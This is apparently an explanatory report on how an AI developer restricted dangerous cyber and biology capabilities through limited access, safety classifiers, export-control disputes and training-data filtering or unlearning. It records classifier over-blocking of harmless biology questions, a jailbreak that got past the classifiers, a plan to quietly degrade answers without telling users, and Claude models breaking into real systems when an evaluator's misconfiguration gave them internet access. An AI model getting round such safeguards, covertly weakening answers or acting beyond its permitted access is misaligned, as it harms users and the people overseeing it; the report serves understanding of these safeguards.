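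Anthropic opened more routes to direct access in the autumn. In October, it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, moving Glasswing members into the top tier and letting other security teams apply for Mythos 5.1. Vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2, released in November, through the cybersecurity and life sciences programmes, while ordinary subscribers and developers can use Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 performs almost as well on most work. On one test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened.

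### What the head start achieved

Anthropic says Glasswing was meant to give defenders a "window of time" to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached attackers. In June 2026, it expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

Partners found flaws quickly. In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

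Repairs went well where an organisation owned the code and employed people to fix it. But open-source projects depend on maintainers, often volunteers, who look after the code and decide what goes into it. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 of these projects. By May it had reported 530 serious flaws, and maintainers had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not write patches fast enough.

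On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November, covering flaws of every severity.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed in a released patch | 629 |

The outside firms had checked only 1,862 of the reports. Anthropic sent the other 3,225, which may include false alarms, directly to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unchecked findings.

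The harshest assessment is *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. Garrity counts 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers without being marked as fixed. By these figures, maintainers have fixed about 4% of the findings they received, compared with about 12% by Anthropic's count.

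KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) attributes the difference to definitions. Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, while VulnCheck counts only entries with the status "fixed". The trend also depends on the definition. VulnCheck found only 15 more fixes between September and November, but Anthropic's dashboard total rose by 208 over the same period, from the 421 given in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Fixing was slow but had not stalled, contrary to Garrity's claim. At that pace, maintainers would need three to four years to clear the 4,458 reports still open.

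That projection is probably too pessimistic, because more than half of the reports were added to the ledger after the September count and many open reports may not need a fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic as not being vulnerabilities and rated six as low severity, with nine still to assess. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. These false alarms and inflated ratings also take up maintainers' time.

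VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. Garrity takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger, but it could equally mean that the head start worked, because a flaw fixed before criminals find it never shows up as exploited. KIberblick points out that the count also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products, and those fixes probably account for most of the benefit.

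### The lapse on the first day

A small group of outsiders began using Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. They got in through the environment of one of Anthropic's vendors, apparently with help from someone who worked for a contractor. The group collects information about unreleased AI models in a private Discord channel. Its members showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and Bloomberg broke the story on 21 April. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's report.

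The outsiders had used the model regularly for two weeks by then and still had access. They said they were motivated by curiosity. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's reporting that they had not used the model for cyberattacks.

Anthropic at first said only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence that its core systems were affected. A spokesperson later said the breach had stayed within that environment, according to SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*. By 29 April the company had publicly confirmed the unauthorised access, according to an update on the technology site devtake (2026).

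No public evidence suggests that this group harmed anyone. The episode is still a bad sign for the restriction, because the outsiders were hobbyists, and Anthropic appears to have learned of them from a press inquiry or a similar report rather than from its own monitoring. A weak barrier makes other intrusions more likely, but the hobbyists' success is not evidence that a particular government also gained access. It therefore does not support the conclusion of David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, that China must already have the model.

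Lindner's other argument is stronger. Thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and "the more they add to this elite group", the more likely the model was to reach someone who should not have it.

### How the risk grows with each organisation

Each organisation that a developer admits has its own employees, contractors and stored credentials, and a lapse in any of them can let an outsider in. Cloud hosts add more openings, and Glasswing partners could use Mythos Preview through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as through Anthropic. Outside testers also need access, often with the safeguards off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards, broke into real computer systems after a misconfiguration in an outside evaluator's environment gave them internet access.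 Nobody stole access in those cases, but another organisation's mistake still led to unauthorised activity.

Suppose each organisation has the same chance, p, of a lapse in a given year, and the lapses are independent. With n organisations, the chance of at least one lapse is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

No one has published a good estimate of p, so the table uses two illustrative values. The last row shows the hypothetical case where each of 200 partners shares its access with two suppliers.

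| Organisations with access | Each has a 0.1% chance per year | Each has a 1% chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| 200 | 18.1% | 86.6% |
| 600 | 45.1% | 99.8% |

If each organisation had a 1% chance of a lapse per year, the June expansion from 50 organisations to 200 would have raised the yearly chance of at least one lapse from about 39% to about 87%. To keep that chance below 10% with 200 organisations, each would have to average less than one lapse in 1,900 years, which few companies could demonstrate.

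Real lapses are not independent. If 50 partners use the same contractor, one careless employee there could expose the access of all 50. For the same average risk per partner, shared weaknesses like this make a year without any lapse more likely, but they make the lapses that do occur much worse. Some partners also have weaker security than others. A water utility probably has fewer security staff than Microsoft, so the later entrants may have raised the average risk per partner as well as the number of places where a lapse could occur, despite Anthropic's entry requirements.

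Two hundred tiny leaks in a containment building can still add up to a small leak. But an outsider who gets into a single partner's account can use the whole model, so we can tell little about the harm from the number of lapses unless we also know who got in and for how long.

The developer has some control over how long an intruder has access, because it can cut off anyone it detects using the model through an API. If each of 200 organisations has a 1% chance of a lapse each year, the developer should expect about two lapses a year. If each lasts two weeks, and the April lapse lasted at least that long, outsiders have access for 28 days of the year. If the developer catches each within a day, that falls to two days. Faster detection may therefore be easier than finding partners with no weak members among them, although two days is still enough time for an attack, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median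 run in the Zero Energy test took under 16 hours.

### Large companies and allied governments

Critics object that restricted releases give powerful organisations another advantage. Security companies with access to Mythos Preview could use it to improve their products while their smaller rivals waited. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. It also points out that selective access lets AI companies make money from models they call too dangerous to sell openly.

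A similar complaint applies to countries. Anthropic presented Glasswing partly as a way to keep the United States and its allies ahead in AI, but even allies could lose access. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early users, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept Mythos Preview after the June export order, but that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its access. A European agency that had planned its work around the model would have had to stop that work because of a decision in Washington.

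Anthropic replies that it chose partners whose fixes would reach many people. When Apple or the maintainers of Linux fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people in countries Anthropic does not serve. A small company that got the model in April could have protected mainly itself. Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security since August, opened applications to more security teams, and cut the price. Mythos Preview cost Glasswing participants $25 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads) once their credits ran out, while Mythos 5.2 costs $8.

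The reply is convincing for widely used software but much weaker for systems that an organisation builds or configures itself. Apple will not find the forgotten server in a hospital's basement or the mistake in a Kenyan bank's payment software, and the hospital and the bank gain little from Glasswing until they can use a similar model directly or through a security product. The reply also does not address competition between security companies, since a partner's better product mainly benefits those who can afford it. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually run such projects, which would at least take the choice of partners away from a company that sells to them.

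Giving more organisations access would answer much of the objection but would also create more chances for a lapse. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. If 100,000 organisations had direct access and each had a 0.1% chance of a lapse per year, there would be about 100 lapses a year. Products that return only patches and alerts could serve many of these organisations with less risk. But testers who have to attack a system to check its defences would still need the model itself.

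## Blocking dangerous subjects with classifiers

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, differed from Mythos 5 only in its safeguards. The most important were classifiers that monitored traffic as people used the model and blocked certain subjects. Later Fable models work in much the same way, although Anthropic has changed what the classifiers block.

### What happens to a flagged request

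Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes the screening for cyberattacks. A small detector called a probe screens all traffic by reading the numbers that Fable 5 computes internally as it processes each conversation. The probe passes anything suspicious to a separate AI model that Anthropic trained to recognise attacks. The results from the probe and this model together determine whether the system blocks the conversation.

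This arrangement saves money because the larger classifier reads only part of the traffic, but a conversation that the probe misses never reaches it. Anthropic therefore has good reason to make the probe oversensitive and let the larger classifier clear the false alarms.

To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected examples of forbidden exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most. It then added attacks from its automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks by AI agents, because it thinks these make widespread abuse possible.

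If the classifiers flag a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice naming the model that replied. If they flag a request that a program sends through the API, the request fails and the program receives a reason, unless its developer has arranged for another model to answer.

A fallback is usually much better than a refusal. A student who asks about cell division still gets a good answer from Opus 4.8. But an attacker also gets Opus 4.8, subject to that model's own safeguards, so the protection depends on how much less capable it is than Mythos 5. With both models' safeguards off, Anthropic asked each to turn known crashes in an old version of Firefox into working exploits. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. The gap was narrower on ExploitBench, which gives credit for each stage of exploiting flaws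 in part of the Chrome browser. Mythos 5 earned 78% of the available credit and Opus 4.8 earned 40%.

Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench runs, in which no one tried to disguise the task. The flag came after 27 turns on average, probably because early steps such as reading code look like ordinary programming. In live use, a customer would keep whatever the model had produced before the flag.

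### The subjects covered

At launch, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and the development of frontier AI systems. In cybersecurity, they were meant to catch exploit writing and other stages of a break-in, such as scouting a network and moving from one machine to the next.

Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of biology and chemistry questions about weapons, but for Fable 5 it blocked most requests in both fields. One reason it gave was a test in which its models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapies use this virus to carry genes into the body. Mythos 5 beat specialised protein models at the task, although Anthropic had not trained it for this. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

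The restriction on AI development covered work such as designing AI chips and building the software that trains large models. Anthropic was concerned about speeding up other developers who might have weaker safeguards. At first it planned to hide the restriction from the users it affected. On 10 June, Willison (2026), a software developer with a widely read blog, drew attention to a passage in the original system card that described this plan. Anthropic would make Fable 5's answers to these requests less effective, for instance by altering the prompt, rather than switch the requests to another model. It expected to do this for about 0.03% of traffic.

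Anthropic changed this on 11 June, and requests about frontier AI development now fall back to an Opus model with a notice, like the others. The notice matters because users who don't know they are getting a deliberately poor answer may rely on it instead of going elsewhere.

Anthropic reported at launch that the classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests. If a typical session had 20, each equally likely to trigger a block, a rate of 5% per session would correspond to about 0.26% per request.

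But the classifiers block some subjects far more than others. Around the time of the launch, an anonymous tester put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5 and published the results as *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. The classifiers blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes. They blocked 11 of 15 on virology, 9 of 15 on college chemistry and 8 of 15 on college medicine. They blocked none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics or the 15 on computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

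The overall rate of 36% means little, because the tester deliberately chose several subjects near the boundary. Fifteen questions per subject is also a small sample. But the pattern fits Anthropic's description of how broadly it blocked biology. A biology teacher would have found Fable 5 nearly useless for lessons, though a programmer could have used it for days without noticing the classifiers.

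### Where to set the threshold

A classifier typically gives each request a score for how dangerous it looks, and the developer blocks requests that score above a chosen threshold. The scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap, since an attacker and a defender can ask for the same thing in the same words. Any threshold will therefore let some harmful requests through, block some harmless ones, or do both.

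Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. With a high threshold, the classifier blocks only requests that look plainly dangerous, catching 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocking 0.1% of the harmless ones. With a low threshold, it blocks doubtful requests too, catching 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocking 3% of the harmless ones.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
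|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 80 | 99 |
| Harmful requests missed | 20 | 1 |
| Harmless requests blocked (false positives) | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | 7.4% | 0.3% |

Lowering the threshold stops 19 more harmful requests but blocks 29,000 more harmless ones, or about 1,500 for each extra harmful request. Harmful requests are so rare that more than 99% of the blocks at the lower threshold are mistakes, even though the classifier allows 97% of harmless requests.

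Whether stopping a harmful request justifies 1,500 interruptions depends on what the request could lead to. Few people would accept that many to stop one spam email, but most would to stop someone getting serious help with a biological weapon. A good fallback model also makes the interruptions easier to accept, because each one disrupts the user less.

Developers hear far more about false positives than about harmful requests that get through, because users complain when they are wrongly blocked, while successful attackers have no reason to report it. Nobody knows how many requests in real traffic are harmful, so developers can't count the ones they missed and have to estimate them from tests. Complaints and lost sales therefore tend to push developers to raise the threshold for blocking, and they need some other incentive to keep it low.

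### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this its "safety margin". According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model. In a later post, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity work into four categories and proposed a scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

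| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
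| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, responding to incidents | Allow, with some blocks by mistake |

The search for software flaws appears in two of these categories, which makes classification hard. A request to check some code looks the same whether the code contains a simple mistake or a flaw that only a top expert would notice. The boundary between the two categories also moves as other companies release better models, because several models might be able to find by December a flaw that only Fable 5 could find in June.

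In engineering, a safety margin is the gap between a structure's expected load and the load at which it fails. A crane that lifts 10 tonnes might be built to hold 30, in case the steel is weaker than expected or someone misjudges a load. Similarly, if Anthropic's classifier underrates a harmful request, the margin means the score may still be high enough to block it. The margin can also protect against a weak jailbreak, since someone who lowers a request's score only slightly may get help with finding an easy flaw but not with an attack.

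But a classifier's margin is a range of its own scores, and a good jailbreak can make a dangerous request score as clearly safe, whereas describing a 40-tonne load differently can't make it weigh nine tonnes. Widening the margin does little against such a jailbreak. Engineers can also measure their margin directly by loading a sample part until it breaks, while testers can attack a classifier for weeks and the next attacker may still use a method they never tried.

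The crane's owner pays once for the extra steel in its safety margin, but the classifier's margin mostly burdens Fable's harmless users, and does so each time it blocks them.

### The June export controls

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the US government forced it off the market. Amazon researchers testing the model had found a way to prompt it that got around the classifiers. Prompted this way, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

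Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised it on 11 June, during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials urged him to speak to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, adding that he was concerned about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's.

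On Friday 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required Anthropic to get a licence before making Fable 5 or Mythos 5 available to anyone abroad or any foreign national in the United States. Under the "deemed export" standard, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it, so the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees.

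Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users that evening. Its other models stayed available. The selected defenders also lost access to Mythos 5, although the bypass involved classifiers on the public version.

The government eased the order in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, more than 100 according to Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*. In a letter quoted in Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had led to "significant progress" on the risks. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

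In exchange, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

Before the models returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier to catch the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The new classifier also interrupts routine coding and debugging more often. The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique and doesn't measure the leak rate for techniques that nobody has reported.

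### Two readings of the same bypass

The government presented the bypass as a threat to national security. Lutnick warned in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic had declined to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. In Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks argues that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious.

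Other officials went further, claiming that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic told the outlet that the first call contained no details and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

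Anthropic had also helped to create the alarm by saying for two months that Mythos models were too dangerous for general release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) cites the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. In later tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found them too. Every model that Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. An attacker who used the bypass this way would have gained almost nothing over one with an ordinary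 account elsewhere. On this reading, Amazon had obtained only low-risk work that Anthropic blocks as a safety margin.

The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of what Amazon obtained. Anthropic named the models that could produce the same results, so others with Amazon's report could check this, and officials have not published an example of anything worse. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the government's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. But most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, and it covers only what Amazon's researchers got from the model, not what a more determined person could have got with the same technique.

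Officials therefore had a reasonable case for a pause while testers found out how much the bypass allowed. But the order was a poor way to do this, because it also took Mythos 5 away from defenders who were using it to fix software. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Its legal basis was also uncertain, because export-control experts told Reuters that the rules do not cover remote access to a model that stays on its developer's computers.

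The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. Semafor reported, according to Tom's Hardware, that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. If the suspicion drove the decision, a better classifier on Fable 5 could not have addressed it, because Mythos users did not face the same restrictions.

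The dispute was hard to settle partly because nobody had agreed in advance how much leakage was acceptable. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted safeguards no one could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods. Unlike a reactor operator, Anthropic had no permitted leak rate, so a single demonstrated leak was enough to take the model off the market.

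### Narrower rules since the summer

On 7 August Anthropic revised the biology classifier. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in much more detail, and asked a range of experts for comments. It then retrained the classifier with new examples produced from those rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in testing. People can now get Fable's help interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and learning biology with far fewer interruptions.

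Raising the threshold blocks fewer harmless requests but also lets through more harmful ones. Retraining can avoid this tradeoff by making the classifier better at telling the two apart. In the earlier example, a classifier with 85% fewer false positives at the low threshold would block 4,500 harmless requests instead of 30,000, and might still miss only one harmful request. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no miss rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new classifier misses more harmful requests than the old one.

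Fable 5.1, released in September, brought a larger change to the cybersecurity restrictions. The model is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 often refused to do, but not to write exploits for them. Requests for penetration testing or for scanning compiled programs, whose source code is not available, also still go to an Opus model. Anthropic expected users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to see about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards. Some of that drop comes from allowing the model to look for vulnerabilities, so it does not mean that the classifiers became 60% more accurate.

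Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking. According to the Fable 5.1 system card, its classifiers cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

Letting users find flaws with Fable 5.1 carries some risk, because an attacker could then ask a less restricted model, such as the open-weight one in Epoch AI's Firefox test, to write the exploit. Anthropic argues that defenders gain more than attackers when people find and report flaws. That is probably right for software whose owners release fixes quickly and whose users install them, but the slow repairs under Project Glasswing suggest that much open-source software is not fixed quickly.

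### What the blocks cost defenders and scientists

Defenders still lose the strongest model when they need to prove that a flaw is serious. A security team can use Fable 5.1 to find a suspected flaw, but if the team asks for a working exploit to confirm the danger, an Opus model takes over. The team can avoid this only if it qualifies for one of Anthropic's verified-access tiers.

The blocks also affect some general programming. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding by AI agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The safeguards probably account for most of the difference.

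An interruption can do much more damage in a long task than in a conversation. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, Fable 5.1 scored zero on any task in which the safeguards intervened. In the anonymous exam test, blocks in Claude Code appeared as errors with no fallback answer. The tester warned that one such error could halt a larger job shared by several AI agents.

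Scientists face the widest restriction. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, because it sent questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. Fable 5.1 still sends life sciences research and development work to Opus models.

Blocking dangerous subjects means losing a considerable amount of useful work. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that would attach to 12 biological targets, an early step in making many drugs. Outside laboratories found that nearly half the designs worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15% in the field.

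Better classifiers may not help these researchers much, because legitimate biology can involve the same work as a weapons programme. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from components of snake venom that cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Researchers on such projects therefore depend on the Life Sciences Verification Program.

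Anthropic defends the broad launch restrictions by saying that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. The blogger thezvi similarly argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that customers could not have had an unrestricted Mythos, so the realistic alternative to a Fable 5 that fell back too often was Opus 4.8 for every request.

The argument is persuasive for people who only occasionally ask about a blocked subject, because they gained a better model for everything else. It is much less persuasive for a drug researcher, whose requests nearly all go to an Opus model. That researcher has lost nothing since the spring, but may now be competing with a company that has access to Mythos.

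## Building models that lack dangerous knowledge

A classifier blocks a dangerous subject only while the model runs behind it. The ability to help with that subject stays in the weights, so someone who jailbreaks the model or steals it can still use that ability. Developers can instead try to build a model that never has the ability, which comes closer than any other restriction to shrinking a reactor's source term. A model that has no knowledge of pathogens cannot teach anyone about them, even if someone steals it.

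Developers can make such a domain-restricted model by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, or by training a finished model further to remove dangerous knowledge, which researchers call unlearning. They can also train a model only on data from one narrow field, such as predicting the shapes of proteins.

### Filtering the training data

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of filtering out material related to biological weapons from this text. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, so they could compare models that differed only in the filtering.

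Their filter had two stages. In the first, a simple program searched every training document for key terms that an AI model had extracted from 24,453 documents on hazardous areas of biology. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to raise concern and went straight into the training set. In the second, a classifier assessed whether each remaining document was about hazardous biology or merely used some of the same words. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training did, because it processed so few documents.

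The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded the 8.42% of pretraining documents that the word search flagged. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase of training, where it cut the discarded share from about 9% to 5%.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to bioweapons but harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on these questions, when random guessing should score 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

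This is a clear result, but the filter had little knowledge to remove. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model scored 50% on the original questions, and today's leading models have far more knowledge of biology than that model did.

The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text covering the missing material, more than ten times as much as models whose developers had added safeguards after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much in absolute terms, at less than 0.06% of the text the models had already been trained on. They think finding good training text may be a greater obstacle than the computing, since the harmless question set and its documents had cost over $200,000 to make.

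They also tried to misinform the models, rather than just keep them ignorant, by adding documents with false information about the same subjects. This often raised the models' scores, perhaps because text about biology helped the models spot cues in the questions.

### When the prompt contains the answer

A filtered model lacks certain facts, but it can still use them when they appear in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. A user can paste in a paper, and an AI agent with a search tool can find one without the user's help.

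Someone who can find the right paper may not need the model to answer these questions, because the researchers designed them so that a non-expert could easily answer them from the abstract. But an attacker needs more than the missing facts, and a model that can read 50 papers, identify where they disagree and explain the difference to a beginner supplies the rest.

A developer that keeps its weights private could make use of this weakness by training a model without the dangerous material, storing that material in a separate database, and connecting the two only for verified customers. A vaccine laboratory would then regain most of what the filter removed, which an identity check alone could not restore. The public would be safer than with a classifier, because a jailbreak cannot extract facts that the model does not have. But anyone who gained access to the laboratory's account could also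 use the database.

### Hazardous and harmless text overlap

Filters miss some hazardous documents and remove some harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filter in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. If those rates held for a collection of 100 million documents and the filter removed 8.42% of them, the results would be as follows.

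| | Documents |
|---|---|
| Hazardous and removed | 3.7 million |
| Harmless but removed (false positives) | 4.7 million |
| Hazardous but missed | 76,000 |

The 76,000 missed documents matter more as models improve, because larger models can learn a subject from fewer examples. The false positives harm legitimate users, mostly by leaving models with poorer knowledge of ordinary biology and medicine.

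Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which discards less harmless text. A biography that mentions the dose of a drug, for example, would lose only the dose. The approach also catches fragments that a document filter would miss. Models can learn from such fragments, as when an early OpenAI model picked up some French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

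Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving the rest of biology. With token filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents instead, the equivalent figure was about one 30th. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

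The effect grew with model size. A small model spends most of its training learning how language works, which it can learn from any text. A large model has already learned this and improves on medical text mainly by learning medicine, which it cannot learn from a filtered collection.

Some abilities don't come from a distinct body of text that a developer could remove. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. To limit hacking, a developer could leave out papers on computer security, but a model finds flaws by reading code and working out how the code might fail. It fixes bugs the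 same way, so removing that skill would ruin the model for programmers.

Testing a data filter is also expensive, because the developer has to train a model to find out whether the filter worked. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists high costs, errors and slow feedback among the difficulties of such experiments. A developer can retrain a classifier within weeks of a complaint, as Anthropic did with its biology safeguards, but the effects of a bad filter may remain until the developer trains its next model.

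### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning avoids retraining from scratch. The developer adjusts a finished model until it does badly on the dangerous subject and as well as before on everything else. In one version, called circuit breaking, further training scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text and preserves that activity for harmless text.

A model treated this way can appear to lack as much knowledge as a filtered one if it is judged only by its answers. In *Deep Ignorance*, circuit breaking did better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the harder version. It also worked when hazardous information was in the prompt, where filtering failed, because the treated models could not easily use that information.

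However, circuit breaking quickly lost its effect when O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on harmless Wikipedia text, as a company might when adapting a model to its own work. The filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge after this training. Circuit breaking probably failed because unlearning mostly suppresses knowledge and leaves it in the weights, where later training can uncover it.

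Shilov and colleagues measured the difference on a small model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. They counted how much biology text each version needed to get back to the level of an ordinary model.

| Method | Biology text needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million tokens |
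| Confining biology to a removable part of the network | 92 million tokens |

This fragility matters most for open-weight models. Unlearning is more useful behind an API, where the developer controls any retraining, and especially when combined with filtering. That combination did best overall in *Deep Ignorance*, but it also failed when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the relevant text.

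### Confining knowledge to removable parts

The last row of the table describes a compromise between filtering and unlearning. Shilov and colleagues set aside a small part of the network before training. Text labelled as biology changed only this reserved part. For text labelled as harmless, they switched the reserved part off so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. After training, they set the reserved part to zero, which removed most of the model's knowledge of biology.

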